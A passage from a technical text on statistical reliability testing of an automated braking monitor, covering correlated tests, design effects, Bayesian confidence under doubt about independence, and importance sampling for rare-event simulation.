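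This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't help an assessor who has no evidence for θ. A regulator who distrusts the maker's 90 percent would be safer requiring a test on the full 29,956 hazards. If the monitor catches them all, an assessor who starts out 50 percent confident ends up 95 percent confident, and one who starts at 90 percent ends at 99.4 percent, so their disagreement about the prior has little effect on the decision.

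## How much do correlated tests weaken the bound?

The 29,956 hazards in the braking monitor's test support a bound of 1 in 10,000 only if each is a separate test. If many are near-repeats of one another, a bad monitor is more likely to catch them all than the formula assumes, so the true bound is higher than the one the assessor calculates.

### Where correlation comes from

The most obvious source of correlation is the camera, which records many frames of each hazard. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give an example from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. A laser-based detector follows a car for some time, loses it for three frames, probably because the car is far away and its black surface absorbs laser light, and then finds it again. If the detector missed 5 percent of frames independently, three misses in a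 row would have a probability of 1 in 8,000. After those misses, tracking software that assumes independence would calculate only an 11 percent chance that the car existed, compared with 87.5 percent for software that allows for persistent misses.

Perception errors are also more dangerous when they persist across frames. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations of a car following another vehicle, in which detecting that vehicle more often prevented more collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75 percent of frames. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, gives the example of a car that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, gets its speed wrong and turns left across its path. Errors caused by rain tend to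 occur together, so engineers need a different rule for combining single-frame error probabilities in rain than in dry weather.

Separate encounters can also be correlated, because they may share one day's weather or one junction's layout. Developers often turn one recorded scenario into hundreds of test cases by changing a speed or a colour. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds the same practice in safety tests of language models, where testers generate many prompts from a few templates.

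Tests can also be correlated because of the software and the way it is used. Besides inputs that stay in a region the program handles badly, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* lists two such causes. One failure can corrupt the program's internal state and make another more likely, or conditions can get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather.

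### The design effect

Survey statisticians have a simple correction for tests that come in groups, or clusters. Let r be the correlation between two outcomes in the same cluster, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. If a single outcome has variance v, the total of m independent outcomes has variance mv. Correlation adds rv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance grows by a factor of

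design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The effective sample size is the number of tests divided by this factor. Suppose the braking monitor's testers have 100,000 frames from 1,000 encounters, 100 frames each, and the monitor has recognised the hazard in every frame:

| Correlation r within an encounter | Effective tests | Zero-failure bound per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 50,250 | 0.00006 |
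| 0.1 | 9,170 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 1,980 | 0.0015 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.003 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the bound is fifty times as high as it would be if every frame were independent. In the last row of the table, each encounter counts as a single observation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same limit for groups of related exam questions.

Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, shows that as an event becomes rarer, r approaches the probability that one member of a cluster has it, given that another does. If r is 0.5, a monitor that misses one frame in a cluster of 100 also misses about half of the other 99. Misses therefore come in clumps of about 50, which gives a test far fewer chances to find one than if the same number of misses were scattered.

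This also explains why clustering weakens the bound so much when a test finds no failures. When testers estimate the rate of a common event, the confidence interval widens only with the square root of the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that a design effect of 1.5 makes the interval 22.5 percent wider. The zero-failure bound is 3 divided by the number of independent tests, so it grows by the full design effect. In the example, the bound becomes 50 times larger, while the interval for a common event would become about 7 times wider.

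Kaur and Noonan both warn that the effective sample size is an approximation. It matches the variance, but the zero-failure bound depends on the chance of seeing no misses. Kaur recommends a *beta-binomial* model, which gives each cluster its own miss probability drawn from a beta distribution. For the 1,000 encounters with r at 0.5, this model gives a bound of about 0.0006 per frame, compared with 0.0015 in the table. The bound is lower because some encounters in the model contain only one or two missed frames, so a bad monitor's misses fall in more encounters and are easier to catch. The effective sample size of 1,980 is cautious if the testers know r, because it corresponds to the worst case for rare misses, in which every affected encounter has the same number of missed frames.

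When clusters differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* treats the average size as a reasonable substitute for m, but Noonan shows that this understates the variance when r is positive, because large clusters contain many more pairs. The correct value is the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. If half of the 1,000 encounters had 20 frames and the other half had 180, the average would still be 100, but the correct m would be 164, and the effective sample size would fall from 1,980 to about 1,210.

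### Choosing the unit and finding r

The requirement limits the miss probability per hazard, but none of the bounds in the table applies to that probability. To bound it, the testers need to score each encounter once, by whether the monitor acted in time. With 1,000 encounters and no misses, the bound is 3 in 1,000. Correlation between frames then no longer matters, but the encounters still have to be independent.

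Kaur's example of a confused unit is the model card, or technical summary, for Claude 2, an older language model from Anthropic. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal to four of them, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent of prompts. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and users receive individual responses. Readers can't calculate the rate per response from the card, because it counts affected prompts rather than harmful responses, and only about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful.

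If testers want to use several outcomes per cluster, they need a value for r, but they cannot estimate it from a test without misses. Every outcome in such a test is the same, so there is no variation within or between clusters from which to calculate a correlation. The test can end without misses whether the monitor's misses are independent or come in long runs.

The testers might instead estimate r from something that happens more often, such as large errors in the monitor's distance estimates. This is risky because r depends on whether two outcomes tend to fall on the same side of the threshold, and Noonan shows that this can differ greatly from the correlation between the underlying scores. In one set of 11,873 reading questions, a language model's scores for questions on the same paragraph had a correlation of −0.003, but the correlation between scores being in the top tenth was 0.064.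 Noonan also constructs a case with a score correlation of exactly zero and a threshold correlation of 0.44.

The value of r also changes with the threshold. In a collection of documents that Noonan analysed, r was 0.135 at the median, which made 1,000 rows equivalent to 217 independent observations. At the 95th percentile r fell to 0.027, and the same rows were equivalent to 621. In other cases r stays high however rare the event becomes. Kaur asks testers to report r or at least an upper limit on it. Without any evidence, the only safe limit is 1, which means counting each cluster as a single observation.

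### Runs of misses

The design effect treats different clusters as independent, so it doesn't fit a long sequence of hazards in which each outcome resembles the one before. For such sequences, Salako and Zhao use a model that Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters: the overall miss probability x, and the probability L that a miss follows a miss. Outcomes are independent if L equals x, and misses come in runs if L is higher.

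To keep the overall share of misses at x, the probability of a miss after a catch has to be (1 − L)x/(1 − x). The chance of catching all of n hazards is therefore

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − L)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

For small x this is close to e^(−(1 − L)xn), so 95 percent confidence takes

n ≈ 3 / [x(1 − L)]

The number of hazards grows by a factor of 1/(1 − L), which is also the average length of a run of misses. For the braking monitor:

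| Probability L that a miss follows a miss | Average run of misses | Hazards needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 29,956 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 59,900 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 299,500 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | endless | no number is enough |

With L at 0.9, the road test grows from 300 million miles to 3 billion. In the last row, every test outcome is the same as the first outcome, so a monitor that misses 1 hazard in 10,000 overall would have a 99.99 percent chance of passing a test of any length.

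A value of 0.9 would be surprising for a single car on the road, since it drives about 333 hours between hazards and the next one will usually differ in place, light and weather. It is much more plausible on a test track, where a crew can stage the same kind of hazard every ten minutes through one wet afternoon. Staging the hazards so close together saves time, but it also makes them similar.

In this deliberately simple model, each outcome depends only on the previous one, and L stays constant. Salako and Zhao point out that the model can represent neither recurring effects, such as seasonal bad weather, nor a software change that alters how failures cluster.

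### When a clean record lowers confidence

An assessor rarely knows L, but may have some doubt that test outcomes are independent. Salako and Zhao build this doubt into conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). The assessor states the usual prior confidence θ that the miss probability is no higher than the goal e, and also states a probability f that successive outcomes are positively correlated. CBI then uses the least favourable prior that fits both statements.

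The sceptic assigns the whole of f to monitors that are slightly too bad, with L equal to 1. As long as f is no larger than 1 − θ, the confidence that the miss probability is below the required bound b, after n hazards without a miss, is approximately

θ(1 − e)ⁿ / [θ(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − θ − f)(1 − b)ⁿ + f(1 − b)]

The last term in the denominator doesn't shrink as the test gets longer, but the numerator does, because even a good monitor should miss something eventually. Suppose θ is 90 percent for a goal of 1 miss in 1 million, and f is only 1 percent:

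| Hazards without a miss | Confidence if independence is certain | Confidence with 1 percent doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| 30,000 | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 98.8% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 3 million | over 99.9% | 81.8% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 0.4% |

With the doubt included, confidence peaks at 98.8 percent after about 68,000 hazards and falls back to its starting value of 90 percent after 2.3 million. Salako and Zhao prove that confidence eventually falls towards zero whenever the assessor gives any weight to positive correlation.

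A monitor that misses 1 hazard in 1 million should miss about ten in the 10 million tests at the end of the table. If the log contains no misses, the test may be faulty. Salako and Zhao suggest that the hazards may all have been easy, or that the generator never produced the difficult ones. The oracle that decides whether an output was correct may also have marked some misses as correct. More tests of the same kind can't rule out any of these explanations.

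A small doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly weaken the bound. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives an example with 100,000 tests, no failures and a goal of 1 in 100,000. If the tests are certainly independent, the 99 percent bound is about 1 in 21,000. If f is 0.35 percent, the bound rises to 1 in 10.

The sceptic's choice of L is arguably extreme. An assessor who gives some weight to positive correlation probably has short runs of misses in mind, but Salako and Zhao set no upper limit on L below 1. If the assessor in the table could rule out values of L above 0.9, confidence would reach 99.5 percent after 100,000 hazards and continue to rise towards certainty. But the assessor would need evidence for that limit, which a clean log can't provide.

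Kaur's advice on AI tests suggests one source of evidence, a *positive control*, which is a system known to have the fault that the test is meant to detect. For the braking monitor, the testers could run a deliberately weakened version through the same hazards. If they recorded no misses for that version either, they would know that the test was too easy or that the oracle wasn't working.

### Monitors that may contain no fault

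The result is better if the monitor may be fault-free, so that θ is the probability of no misses at all. A perfect monitor can produce a clean record of any length, and the numerator stays at θ. As n grows, the confidence levels off at

θ / [θ + (1 − b)f]

With θ at 70 percent and f at 10 percent, this is 87.5 percent. The braking monitor would reach 86.4 percent after 30,000 hazards, and unlimited further testing could add only about one more percentage point. By then, the only remaining explanations of the clean record are that the monitor is perfect or that the outcomes are so strongly correlated that the test provides no evidence about the monitor.

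Reaching 95 percent confidence from the same starting point requires f to be below 3.7 percent. If f is 30 percent, it accounts for all the belief not placed in a perfect monitor, and the confidence stays at 70 percent however many hazards the monitor catches. An assessor with such strong doubts should look for evidence of independence before paying for the test.

### Why one miss can support more confidence than none

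If the monitor misses one hazard and then catches all the following ones, L can't be 1, because a miss would then have been followed only by misses. The sceptic has to choose a lower value, so a long run of catches after the miss is again evidence that the monitor isn't bad.

The assessor still needs a floor for the miss probability, since otherwise a single miss would remove all confidence. With a floor of 1 in 100 million, and the same θ of 90 percent and f of 1 percent as before, the Klotz model gives roughly these values:

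| Hazards | Confidence with no miss | Confidence with one isolated miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 98.4% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 98.8% | 61% |
| 1 million | 97.1% | 99.4% |
| 3 million | 81.8% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 0.4% | 98.7% |

A record with one miss becomes better than a clean record after about 560,000 hazards. This mainly shows that a very long clean record should prompt questions about the test. Because a miss makes the record far worse in a test of ordinary length, the result is no reason to welcome one, and it offers no practical way to reach the target sooner.

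Salako and Zhao write that after some failures the confidence eventually approaches certainty, but in this example that holds only over a limited range. After 20 million hazards with one miss, the confidence would fall to about 1 percent, because a monitor exactly at its goal should have missed about twenty.

More misses require more testing, and consecutive misses require more than isolated ones because they are direct evidence of clustering. If the misses are isolated and the prior beliefs set f at least as large as θ, the confidence is zero however much testing follows. The sceptic can then assume that every good monitor has an L of 1, which would mean that no good monitor could have missed one hazard and caught the next.

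### When assuming independence does little harm

In Salako and Zhao's examples, the curves with and without doubt almost overlap at first, and they stay together longest for the assessor who was most confident in the monitor before the test. The doubt begins to matter when the test has made an ordinary bad monitor so unlikely that f is the largest remaining reason for concern. For an assessor with 90 percent prior confidence, a doubt of 1 percent lowers confidence by only about half a percentage point at 7,500 hazards, where confidence is about 95 percent, but it makes 99 percent confidence unreachable.

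A small f weakens the bound much less when the monitor may be fault-free. In the example with 100,000 tests, if the probability θ of perfection is 70 percent and independence is certain, the 99 percent bound is 3.7 in 100,000. An f of 0.35 percent raises it only to about 4.4 in 100,000.

Weak correlation also does little harm if the assessor can show that it is weak. If L is 0.1, the braking monitor needs about 33,300 hazards instead of 29,956. Negative correlation, in which a miss makes the next one less likely, hardly affects the result of a test with no misses. It can arise when testers alternate difficult and easy hazards, but a long record without misses is evidence against it.

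### How to arrange the tests

For a fixed number of tests, many small clusters are better than a few large ones. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* discusses this for health surveys, which often cover 30 people in each of 30 places. If the design effect is 2, the 900 interviews give as much information as 450 independent ones, and r is about 0.034. Interviewing only 10 people in each place would reduce the design effect to 1.3, so a third of the interviews would give half of the information.

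Adding tests to existing clusters soon stops helping. With k clusters and a correlation of r within each cluster, the effective sample size can't exceed k/r, however large the clusters are. If hazards staged on the same day have a correlation of 0.1, a hundred days of testing are equivalent to at most 1,000 independent hazards.

The track crew that stages one hazard every ten minutes completes 144 a day and would need 208 days if the hazards were independent. If hazards on the same day have a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 2.4 and the test takes about 17 months. If the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 15.3 and the test takes almost nine years. At that correlation, staging only ten hazards per session would reduce the number of hazards needed from 458,000 to 57,000, but the crew would need 5,700 sessions that differ in day or place. Several crews at distant tracks could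 work in parallel, as long as they don't all use the same few dummy pedestrians and parked cars.

Testers who can't estimate r can record one outcome per cluster. All frames of an encounter count as one test, and so do all variants of a recorded scenario. Kaur applies the same rule to experts who probe an AI system and choose each attempt based on the last one. A campaign of a hundred such attempts is one trial, and a second trial needs a fresh start with a different operator or random seed. For the braking monitor, 30,000 variants of 300 recorded scenarios would count as 300 tests. If the monitor missed none of them, the bound would be only 1 in 100.

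## How does importance sampling reduce the number of tests, and when does it mislead?

Most of the 29,956 hazards in the braking monitor's test are easy ones that even a poor monitor would catch. Testers could learn more from each test by staging mostly difficult hazards, such as pedestrians in dark clothes at night, but the monitor would then miss a larger share than it does on the road. In *importance sampling*, testers draw hazards from a deliberately harsher distribution and correct for the difference by weighting each result by how common such a hazard is in real operation. In favourable cases, this cuts the number of tests by a factor of thousands. In unfavourable cases, the estimated miss rate is far too low, and the results show no sign of the error.

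### The cost of plain simulation

Plain simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation, draws hazards from the operational profile and counts the misses. If n hazards are independent and the monitor misses each with probability p, the share missed has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by p gives the relative standard error, which for small p is close to

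1/√(np)

Since np is the expected number of misses, estimating p with a relative error of 10 percent takes about 100 misses, which requires testing about 100/p hazards. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule in powers of ten, with 10ʳ⁺² runs needed to estimate a probability near 10⁻ʳ.

Measuring the miss probability of a braking monitor at its limit of 1 miss in 10,000 takes 1 million simulated hazards. That is 33 times as many as the zero-failure test needs, because that test only has to show that the probability is below a limit.

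### How the weights work

Let f(x) be the probability of hazard x in the operational profile and g(x) its probability in the test. Each test result gets the weight w(x) = f(x)/g(x), also called the likelihood ratio. If I(x) is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the estimate of the miss probability is

(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ), summed over the n tests

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated tests is the true value. To see why, take the average of one weighted result over the test distribution:

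Σ g(x) × [f(x)/g(x)] × I(x) = Σ f(x) I(x) = p

The test distribution g cancels out as long as it is above zero for every hazard that occurs in operation and that the monitor could miss.

Being unbiased does not make an estimate precise. For a relative standard error of 10 percent, the number of tests is

n = 100 × (E[w²I]/p² − 1)

where E[w²I] is the average of the squared weighted results over the test distribution. A few misses with very large weights can make this average enormous.

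The earlier braking monitor misses 1 hazard in 100,000 by day and 1 in 1,000 at night, and 1 percent of hazards occur at night. If testers stage half of the hazards at night, a miss at night counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a miss, and a miss by day as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The test produces 25 times as many misses as plain simulation, but it needs 5.00 million hazards for a 10 percent error, compared with 5.03 million. The saving is small because about half of the misses in operation happen by day, and this test contains only half as many daytime hazards as the profile. The best split, with about 9 percent of the hazards at night, needs 3.0 million.

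If the monitor missed only 1 daytime hazard in 10 million, staging half of the hazards at night would reduce the number of hazards needed from 9.9 million in plain simulation to about 390,000. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that producing more failures does not in itself give a better estimate than plain simulation.

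In theory there is a perfect test distribution. It contains only hazards that the monitor misses, in the proportions in which they occur in operation:

g(x) = f(x) I(x) / p

The ideal sampling distribution draws only hazards that the monitor misses, in proportion to how often they occur in operation. Every test is then a miss with a weight equal to the miss rate p, so a single test gives p exactly. Testers can't use this distribution, because they would already have to know p and every hazard that the monitor misses. But they can judge the distributions they do have against it.

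### A worked example

Suppose a monitor fails whenever a disturbance, such as the error in a distance reading, is more than 4 standard deviations above its average. If the disturbance is normally distributed, the failure probability is 0.0000317. Estimating this probability with a relative error of 10 percent takes about 3.2 million runs of plain simulation (100 divided by the probability).

Now draw the disturbance from a normal distribution of the same width centred on 4. Half of the runs exceed 4. The weight is the ratio of the two bell curves, which simplifies to

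w(x) = e^(8 − 4x)

A run that lands on 4.2 counts as 0.00015 of a failure, a run on 5 as 0.000006, and a run on 3.9 as nothing because it isn't a failure. To find the number of runs needed, average the squared weights over the runs above 4. The exponents combine into another bell curve, and the result is

E[w²I] = e¹⁶ × P(Z > 8) = 5.53 × 10⁻⁹

where Z is a standard normal variable. Dividing by the square of 0.0000317 gives 5.51. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 100 gives 451 runs, about 7,000 times fewer than plain simulation.

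The choice of centre matters a great deal:

| Centre of the test distribution | Share of runs above 4 | Runs for a 10 percent error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain simulation) | 0.003% | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5,300 |
| 4 | 50% | 450 |
| 6 | 97.7% | 3,200 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 1.1 million |

With the centre at 8, almost every run is a failure, yet the method is hardly better than plain simulation. Most real failures lie just above 4, where few runs land, and those few have weights thousands of times larger than the rest.

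### Finding a test distribution

The worked example is easy because it has one variable and the failures are easy to locate. A road hazard has many variables, and testers don't know in advance which combinations cause the monitor to miss it.

A common starting point is *exponential tilting*, in which testers multiply the original density by e^(θx) and rescale it so that the total probability is 1. Tilting moves the centre of a standard normal distribution to θ, and it turns an exponential distribution into another exponential with a different mean. Testers then only have to choose θ for each variable.

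The *cross-entropy method* chooses such numbers automatically. It searches a given family of distributions for the one closest to the perfect distribution, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In each round, the testers draw runs from the current distribution, keep the most dangerous ones (the worst 1 percent, say), and fit the distribution to those runs, weighted back to the operational profile. The next round starts from the fitted distribution, so its worst runs are even more dangerous. After enough rounds, the runs they keep are actual failures.

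More recent methods use machine learning. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) addresses simulators that are slow and need a lot of compute. A statistical model of the simulator's output, which needs much less compute, can indicate where the failures probably are, and the simulator runs concentrate on those places.

### Results for automated driving

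Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, applied the cross-entropy method to a problem very close to the braking monitor's. (Ding Zhao, the lead author, is not the Zhao of the Bayesian studies discussed earlier.) They simulated a car with automatic emergency braking, modelled on a 2011 Volvo, while slower cars cut in ahead of it. From 403,581 lane changes recorded in Michigan, they took the roughly 174,000 in which the gap was closing and fitted distributions for the other car's speed, the gap, and the time to collision. They then tilted the distributions for the gap and the time to collision towards smaller values.

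A *conflict* was a lane change in which the car came too close to the one that had cut in. Estimating the conflict rate to within 20 percent at 80 percent confidence took 364 lane changes with importance sampling and about 5,900 without it, a factor of 16. The 364 do not include the search for the test distribution, which used ten rounds of 100 lane changes, apparently for each of three speed ranges.

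The paper puts forward a much larger figure, 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than driving, which compares miles driven with miles simulated. In ordinary traffic, the recorded cars drove 7.64 miles for every relevant lane change, while each simulated lane change covered about 0.045 miles. Skipping the driving between lane changes therefore accounts for a factor of 170, which simulation without importance sampling would also have saved. For crashes, which were about a thousand times rarer than conflicts, the total reduction in miles was a factor of 11,700, and importance sampling probably contributed a factor of 70 or more to that.

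In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied importance sampling to whole driving systems, including one that steers from camera images. In their simulation, the test car and five others drove along two kilometres of a Californian motorway. About 500 random numbers set the starting positions, speeds and driving styles. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The cross-entropy method found a distribution in which other cars boxed in the test car and those behind it drove 20 percent faster. Sampling from this distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain simulation.

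That is a small gain compared with the 7,000 in the worked example. Each run's weight is a product of ratios, one for each random number, so with 500 random numbers the weights easily become too uneven to use. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore kept the test distribution close to ordinary traffic.

At the strictest threshold for the system without a camera, 100,000 weighted runs put the probability of danger at 19.8 in a million, with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of plain runs gave 20 in a million, with a standard error of 14.1. But the search had already used 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. If plain simulation had used all 600,000, its standard error would have been about 6 in a million, better than the weighted result. The search reduces the total number of runs needed only when the event is rarer than this or a much shorter search is enough. O'Kelly and colleagues report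 similar behaviour from far smaller rounds with the camera-based system.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried two of these methods on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Earlier tests had mostly used simple driving programs. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the testers added errors to that vehicle's perceived position. A widely used textbook driving model crashed in 40 percent of plain runs, while the commercial planner had no crashes in 2,000. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the planner's crash probability is about 1 in 670.

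The first method, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely errors that cause a crash. It produced crashes in 94.6 percent of 300 runs, but they tended to follow a single pattern. The second method trains a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, on the most dangerous errors found so far. It produced crashes in 3.1 percent of 300 runs, but these were more varied and resulted from much more likely errors. At the price of renting computers, finding a crash cost about 2 cents with the first method and 52 cents with the second.

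Both methods can help engineers fix the planner, but neither result is a crash probability, because Warner and colleagues did not reweight the crashes to reflect ordinary driving. They also assumed the worst sensor errors the specification permits instead of measuring real ones, so even a correctly weighted result would be a conservative estimate for the truck as built.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

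The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if a collision threatens. It is needed so rarely that engineers have to estimate its performance by simulation. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), jet airliners now collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours. At today's 75 million hours a year, that is one collision every nearly nine years. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists collision avoidance among the applications of the cross-entropy method.

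Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft carries it, so about one collision in eight would still happen. This fraction is not the system's miss probability, because it presumably includes collisions in which the pilot did not act on a correct alert in time, and it may include others caused by the avoiding manoeuvre itself.

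A residual risk of one in eight is also easy to measure once there are realistic collision courses to test. Plain simulation of 700 of them would estimate it to within 10 percent. Importance sampling is useful here mainly because collision courses are so rare in ordinary traffic. The braking monitor also needs it because misses should be rare even when a hazard is present, at only 1 in 10,000 hazards.

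### When the test distribution leaves out a way of failing

Suppose the monitor in the worked example also fails when the disturbance is below −3. That happens with probability 0.00135, so the total failure probability is 0.00138. The testers don't know about this second kind of failure and still draw their runs around 4. In 450 runs they see about 225 failures, all above 4. They report a failure probability of about 0.0000317, which is 44 times too low, with a standard error of 10 percent.

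The estimator is still unbiased, but only because of runs that the testers will never see. About one run in 780 billion would land below −3, and its weight would be at least 485 million. Such runs would correct the shortfall in the average, but only over far more tests than anyone could run.

Arief and colleagues prove that this happens generally in two-sided examples of this kind. As the failures become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the error calculated from the runs stays small with high probability. Checks on the weights don't help, because they cover only the runs drawn. For example, a common check, the effective sample size (Σw)²/Σw², can show only whether a few weights dominate among those runs.

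In a companion paper, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) used standard software on a two-variable problem they had constructed with two separate regions of failure. A simple cross-entropy search found only one region and gave estimates about 50 percent too low, even though its reported relative error was mostly below 5 percent. Multilevel splitting, which estimates a rare event through a series of less rare ones, was 30 to 40 percent too low. With a mixture of two normal distributions, the cross-entropy search found both regions and performed well.

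The 2018 driving results may contain the same error. O'Kelly and colleagues compared weighted and plain estimates for two driving systems at four thresholds each. In seven of the eight comparisons, the weighted estimate was lower than the estimate from the largest plain sample, twice by about 2.5 standard errors. The thresholds overlap, so the comparisons are far from independent and this pattern could be chance. But it would also appear if the test distribution had undersampled some kinds of dangerous traffic.

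*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often a language model produces rare outputs such as harmful text, calls the problem under-coverage. Its remedy is to look for a test distribution that makes every kind of harmful output more likely by a similar factor. This is a sensible aim, but testers can check whether they have achieved it only for the kinds of harmful output they have found.

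Testers might discover that the braking monitor is worse at detecting pedestrians at night and concentrate their tests on those cases. If it also fails on one kind of lorry in bright sunshine, the harsher test will contain fewer such lorries than ordinary driving does, and the estimate will miss most of their contribution to the miss rate.

### Methods that guarantee an upper bound

If testers knew every failure region, they could avoid the problem by covering them all. In the example with failures above 4 and below −3, drawing half the runs around each value gives the right answer with a 10 percent error after about 740 runs. The points 4 and −3 are *dominating points*, the most likely failure in each region. Arief and colleagues prove that a mixture centred on all the dominating points is efficient, under certain conditions on the distribution and the shape of the failure regions.

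It is difficult to find all the failure regions in software that nobody can analyse. Deep-PrAE therefore calculates an upper bound on the failure probability instead of its exact value. It relies on *orthogonal monotonicity*, the assumption that a situation which causes a failure would still cause one if any of its variables became more extreme. Under this assumption, a monitor that catches one hazard would also catch all milder ones. For example, if a braking monitor stops the car in time at 20 metres per second with 50 metres' warning, it would also do so at any lower speed with any longer warning.

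In the first stage, the testers run a batch of situations from any sampler and mark as safe every situation that the results rule out as a failure. They count all other situations as failures, even those that the system might handle. The resulting region contains every real failure, but its jagged boundary has far too many dominating points. The testers therefore use a neural network to draw a smoother boundary, which they adjust until it counts as safe only situations already marked safe. In the second stage, an optimisation program finds the dominating points of the smoothed region, and importance sampling estimates the region's probability. This probability can't be lower than the true failure probability, but the estimate can be, because of sampling error. The chance that it falls short by more than a chosen margin is limited to a small, chosen probability.

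Arief and colleagues tested this on a simulated car following another that brakes and accelerates at random. The neural network reduced the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42. The method needed about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds to find out whether the crash probability was below 1 in 100 million, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation. The car used the same textbook driving model that crashed often in Warner and colleagues' tests, so the result is weak evidence about commercial software.

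The saving depends on the monotonicity assumption, which is plausible for a simple rule that compares distance with speed. A camera-based monitor could easily violate it, for example by recognising a pedestrian at 15 metres but missing the same pedestrian at 25 metres because of a reflection. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not apply to such systems. They suggest training a mapping to different variables in which the assumption holds, but leave this to future work. The method also requires a known distribution of situations that is normal or at least has few extreme values.

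Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, need no assumption about the shape of the failure region. They draw a share α of the runs from a distribution aimed at suspected failures and the rest from the original profile. This is called a defensive mixture. Since g is always at least (1 − α)f, no weight can exceed

W = 1/(1 − α)

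With bounded weights, there is an upper bound on the failure probability that holds for any number of runs n with confidence 1 − β:

weighted estimate + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1))

V is the variance of the weighted results. The last term allows for failures that have not yet appeared. In the example with two kinds of failure, suppose the testers draw 450 runs, half from the original distribution and half around 4. Nearly three-quarters of such tests would contain no run below −3, so their estimates would still be about 44 times too low. But the last term alone is 3.8 percent at 95 percent confidence, well above the true rate of 0.14 percent. The bound is correct but too loose to be much use until there are many more runs.

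One of the paper's tests resembles the braking monitor. A car has to brake for the one ahead, from starting positions that were safe in a simplified model that assumed hard braking at 8 metres per second squared. With gentler braking at 3 metres per second squared, the cars collided in 0.845 percent of cases, all from a narrow band of starting positions. The weighted bound approached this value faster than the ordinary binomial bound. In the other test, on a small drone, a million runs gave a bound of 0.0138 with importance sampling and 0.0143 without, compared with a true value of about 0.0137. The improvement was small partly because the drone's failures were not very rare, and partly because only 15 percent of the runs came from the harsher distribution.

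### What a test without a miss proves

If the braking monitor catches every hazard in a harsher test, the weighted estimate is zero and so is its calculated standard error. Neither number means anything, and the testers have to return to the zero-failure bound. By the rule of three, the miss probability *under the test distribution* is at most 3/n. In operation a kind of hazard can be more common than in the test by at most the largest weight W, so

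miss probability in operation ≤ 3W/n

An earlier example from the nuclear industry illustrates this. Only six of the 3,000 successful tests (0.2 percent) were of a kind that made up 10.2 percent of demands in operation, so each has a weight of 51. The formula gives a bound of 5.1 percent, slightly above the exact 4 percent because six tests are too few for the rule of three to be accurate.

The weights always average 1 over the test distribution, since the probabilities in the profile have to add up to 1. The largest weight therefore can't be below 1. **Without some knowledge of where the misses are, a harsher test that ends without a miss never supports a lower bound than an ordinary test of the same length.** For the braking monitor, with 1 percent of hazards at night:

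| Test plan | Largest weight | Hazards without a miss to show 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent at night, as in operation | 1 | 29,956 |
| 50 percent at night | 1.98 | 59,300 |
| 90 percent at night | 9.9 | 296,600 |
| All at night, after proof that the monitor cannot miss by day | 0.01 | 299 |

The second and third plans require more hazards because they test the monitor less often by day, when 99 percent of its hazards occur. In the last row, the proof removes all daytime hazards from the calculation, leaving only the weight at night. Ray and Thakkar's tool reduces the number of runs in the same way.

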